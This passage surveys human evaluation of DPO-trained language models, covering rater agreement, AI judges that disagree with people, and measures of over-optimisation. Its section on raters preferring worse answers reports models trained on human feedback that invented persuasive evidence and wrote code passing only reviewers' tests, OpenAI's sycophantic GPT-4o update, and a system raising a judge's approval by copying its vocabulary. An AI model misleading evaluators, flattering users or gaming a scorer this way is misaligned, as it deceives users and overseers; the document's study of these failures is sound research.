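In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared the same 120 pairs of answers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This excludes a sixth rater, whom the researchers left out and who agreed less with the others. In 63% of the disagreements between two raters, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether a difference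 mattered rather than which answer was better.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better, which is a good reason to record the strength of each preference.

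Agreement depends heavily on the question and the material. In *TaP* (2025), where people compared answers from two different language models and could choose a tie, agreement approached 80%. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people judged whether an answer broke one specific rule and agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. An AI judge agreed with them almost as often, 86.7% of the time.

Disagreement among people puts a ceiling on how often any scorer can agree with a single rater. Suppose 80% of people would prefer the first answer in every pair. Two randomly chosen raters then agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, and a perfect scorer, which always picks the majority's choice, agrees with a rater 80% of the time. But 68% agreement could also arise if people were unanimous on 36% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. The perfect scorer would then reach only 68%. In general, if two raters agree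 on a share A of decisive comparisons, the ceiling lies between A and:

$$\frac{1 + \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

A reward model that agrees with individual voters 70% of the time may be close to the best possible result, or 10 points short of it. Developers can help tell which by collecting several votes on each pair in a shared subset, then checking the reward model on the pairs where people clearly agree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each response, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the responses. An AI judge giving yes-or-no verdicts matched the human label on 93% of these, and it performed worse as the raters agreed less.

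Raw agreement can also overstate a judge's accuracy when one model usually wins. In Goel and colleagues' study of research plans, GPT-5 agreed with the majority of experts on 75.3% of pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 73.9%. Their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were much further apart, at 0.44 and 0.27. The experts favoured the trained model in about 70% of comparisons, so a judge that always chose it would have agreed with them about that often.

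### What people thought of DPO-trained models

Apart from the original DPO study and the Arena experiment, few human evaluations compare a DPO model with its starting point. In *TUR-DPO*, Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026) trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their method adds scores for an answer's reasoning and accuracy to DPO, and gives uncertain pairs less weight. For each task, two raters compared 200 answers with those of a strong language model, and the researchers resolved disagreements.

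| Training | Dialogue, human win rate | Summaries, human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| DPO | 64.7% | 60.5% |
| PPO | 67.9% | 63.7% |
| TUR-DPO | 67.2% | 64.1% |

DPO improved on supervised fine-tuning by 6.5 points on dialogue and 4.6 points on summaries. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these leads imply that people would prefer the DPO model to the supervised one about 57% of the time on dialogue and 55% on summaries. Each win rate in the table has a margin of error of nearly 7 points, so neither gain is certain by itself. The raters agreed fairly well, with kappas between 0.63 and 0.71.

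Like the human raters, the AI judges ranked TUR-DPO above DPO on both tasks, but the two groups disagreed about some individual answers. Abas and colleagues found that the AI judges sometimes rewarded fluent but weakly supported claims that people marked down, particularly when the claims involved obscure names.

Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *PolyAlign* that people and AI judges disagreed about DPO itself. They trained four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters to answer in English and Chinese. For 100 prompts per language, four people rated each English answer and two rated each Chinese one. The AI judges were Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.3-70B. The judges' columns below are averages over the four models.

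| Language and model | People (1–5) | Qwen judge (0–100) | Llama judge (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, base | 3.75 | 58.4 | 57.6 |
| English, DPO | 3.30 | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Chinese, base | 3.70 | 63.4 | 62.3 |
| Chinese, DPO | 3.18 | 59.0 | 57.5 |

In Chinese, people and both judges scored DPO lower on average. In English, people scored it lower, but the judges scored it higher in seven of eight comparisons. The human scores for English fell most for naturalness, from 3.80 to 3.10, while the Qwen judge's naturalness score rose for all four models. Sai Teja and colleagues suggest that AI judges may give higher scores to answers that resemble a reference answer or a familiar assistant style.

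The raters agreed closely, with an alpha of 0.83 in English, so careless rating is unlikely to explain the difference. But there were only 25 prompts per language for each of the four models, and the human figures do not show which models got worse. The training data was also unusual for a chat model, since much of it came from reading-comprehension datasets with answers of only a few words. The study is better evidence that an AI judge can get the direction of a change wrong than that DPO usually makes models worse.

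A third study, *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026), tested whether better preference pairs help a 4-billion-parameter Arabic and English model follow Islamic ethical and legal traditions. Experts wrote example answers and marked unacceptable ones, which produced about 2,800 supervised examples and 5,400 preference pairs. Three senior experts compared the models blind on 150 new prompts. All the models went through DPO, so the comparisons test the added data and not DPO itself.

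With the supervised examples added, the experts preferred the new model in 51.3% of judgements and the old one in 14.4%, and chose "tie" or "both fail" in the rest. Adding the preference pairs as well made a smaller difference, 28.0% against 20.9%. The new pairs made up less than 3% of the 195,000 used in DPO, so a large effect would have been surprising.

The second result is not statistically significant (p = 0.166), but the p-value depends on how the votes are counted. Sencar and colleagues used the majority verdict on each prompt and left out prompts without one. This discards a lot of data when raters seldom agree, and here their kappa was only 0.036. Treating all 220 decisive judgements as independent would give a p-value of about 0.02, but it would ignore any similarity between votes on the same prompt. Resampling whole prompts, as with repeated answers, avoids both problems. The three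 experts had also led the teams that built the data, so independent experts might judge differently.

### When people prefer worse answers

Even a large, well-run study measures only what raters prefer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback can make wrong answers more convincing. The study used PPO to train two models with 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

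For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. This imitated their reviewers, who typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students had ten minutes per program. The last column in the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

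| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Human error rate, before / after | Wrong answers accepted, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

Reviewers approved of the trained models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. The trained reading model invented or selected evidence more persuasively and contradicted itself less when it was wrong. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote, even when it failed the full set. Reviewers spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers, so less effort doesn't explain the results. When the researchers rewarded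 correctness instead, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, so flaws in the original reward seem to be the cause.

Users' approval also misled OpenAI before it released the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Automatic evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model.

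Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. An earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A larger trial of the same kind would probably not have helped, because more votes reduce random error but not the bias from a shared liking for flattery. OpenAI now plans to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

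Neither case tested DPO. Wen and colleagues used PPO, and OpenAI describes its method as reinforcement learning with several reward signals. DPO could plausibly have the same problem if the preference labels come from people who miss the same errors or like the same flattery, but these cases don't show how often that happens.

One reply is that the raters did badly because they were rushed. Wen and colleagues gave readers three minutes for a 5,000-token passage, which takes about 15 minutes to read at a typical speed. The readers' error rate was already above 40% before training, so they were close to guessing. The answer key came from people without a time limit, which shows that people can do much better. Expertise can also help. Goel and colleagues' experts noticed that the trained model's research plans had become less feasible, which the training grader did not detect. OpenAI's testers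 noticed a problem that did not appear in the user trial.

Better tools may also help raters agree. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, people relabelled some preference pairs. Unaided raters matched the original human labels 81% of the time in one group of tasks and 76% in another. Raters helped by language models and retrieved examples matched them 93% and 84% of the time. The original labels could be wrong, but the gain suggests that some disagreement comes from facts that unaided raters could not check.

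These measures reduce the problem but don't remove it. Wen and colleagues did not vary their raters' time or expertise, so their experiment cannot show how much either would help. Sencar and colleagues' experts had years of training and still agreed little on individual prompts. When a task has a checkable answer, the developer should rely on the check. For other tasks, it helps to mix in some questions with known answers and record how often raters accept a wrong answer from each model. If that rate rises after DPO, the raters' preference for the new model on harder questions is weaker evidence of quality.

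### When the measures disagree

In an invented example, a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and compares it with its starting model on 800 prompts. One person votes on each prompt, with no ties.

| Measure | Trained model's win rate |
|---|---|
| Labelling reward model | 75% |
| Independent reward model | 60% |
| AI judge, corrected for length | 54% |
| Human votes | 51% (95% interval 47.5% to 54.5%) |

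The 75% win rate is weak evidence of quality, because the reward model that produced it also labelled the training pairs. The human votes make a large gain unlikely, since a true win rate of 60% would almost never produce 51% in 800 votes. The independent reward model's 60% is therefore probably too high. Errors that favoured neither model would have moved its result towards 50%, so some of its errors must favour the trained model, perhaps because the two reward models learned from similar data or both overrate long answers. The length-corrected result of 54% fits the explanation that both overrate long answers but does not prove it. With 800 prompts, chance could also explain the difference between 54% and 51%.

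The votes don't show whether the trained model is slightly better, equally good or slightly worse. If its true win rate were 53%, a study of this size would detect the lead only about 40% of the time. Confirming a true rate of 51% would take almost 20,000 votes, which is seldom worth the cost. The votes also don't show whether the answers became more or less accurate.

Overall win rates don't show whether a gain on one type of prompt has cancelled a loss on another. The developer can look at each type separately, but should test any difference on new prompts before relying on it. With eight types and 100 votes on each, there is about a 20% chance of a win rate of 60% or more on at least one type, even if the models are equally good.

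On this evidence, the developer has no good reason to replace the starting model. Trying a different labelling reward model or an earlier checkpoint would be a better use of the budget than collecting more votes on this one. Other combinations of results call for different responses:

| Pattern | What it suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| All measures rise, including correctness | The model has probably improved for prompts like these | Check for faults that raters may like, such as flattery |
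| Only the labelling reward model's score rises | The model has learned that reward model's particular tastes | Change the labelling reward model or the pairs |
| Human preference rises while correctness falls | Answers have become more appealing or convincing but less reliable | Don't release the model for factual work; look for the errors that raters missed |
| Between two checkpoints, the proxy score rises while human preference falls | Over-optimisation | Return to the earlier checkpoint and confirm the result on new prompts |

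Comparing the two checkpoints with each other is the better way to identify the last pattern. If the earlier one beats the starting model in 57% of 800 votes and the later one does so in 53% of another 800, the 4-point difference has a standard error of 2.5 points, so it could easily be chance. A direct comparison with 800 votes in total, half as many, has a standard error of 1.8 points.

When a scorer and people disagree about a trained model, the scorer may have been wrong from the start, or training may have made it worse. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, separates the two with the proxy gap, which is the proxy score minus an independent measure of quality on the same scale. Comparing the gap before and after training shows how much it has grown:

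$$\text{growth} = \big[\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\big] - \big[\hat J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]$$

Here Ĵ is the average proxy score and J is the independent measure. A win rate against the starting model can't be used for this, because the starting model would score 50% against itself under any scorer, which makes the initial gap zero by definition. The developer instead needs a separate score for each model, such as the share of answers that an AI judge accepts and the share that careful human checkers accept. Two invented cases show the difference:

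| Case | Judge accepts, before / after | Checkers accept, before / after | Gap, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge lenient from the start | 80% / 90% | 60% / 70% | 20 / 20 points |
| Judge less accurate after training | 62% / 90% | 60% / 62% | 2 / 28 points |

In the first case, the judge scores both models too high but measures the 10-point improvement correctly. In the second, it scores the starting model almost correctly, but nearly all of the measured gain comes from new scoring errors.

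Wahi's paper presents a theoretical framework and no new experiments on language models, but it cites a practical case in which a change to a system's prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system became no more precise at identifying defects.

The gap is an average, so it can stay the same while the judge's errors shift from one type of answer to another. Wahi therefore recommends reporting both scores as well as the gap. A growing gap doesn't prove that the model learned to exploit that scorer, since any change in its answers could make them harder to judge. Measuring the gap for a scorer kept out of training helps separate these explanations. If only the labelling reward model's gap grows, the model has probably learned to exploit it. If both gaps grow by similar amounts, the two scorers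 may share a weakness, or the new answers may be harder to judge.
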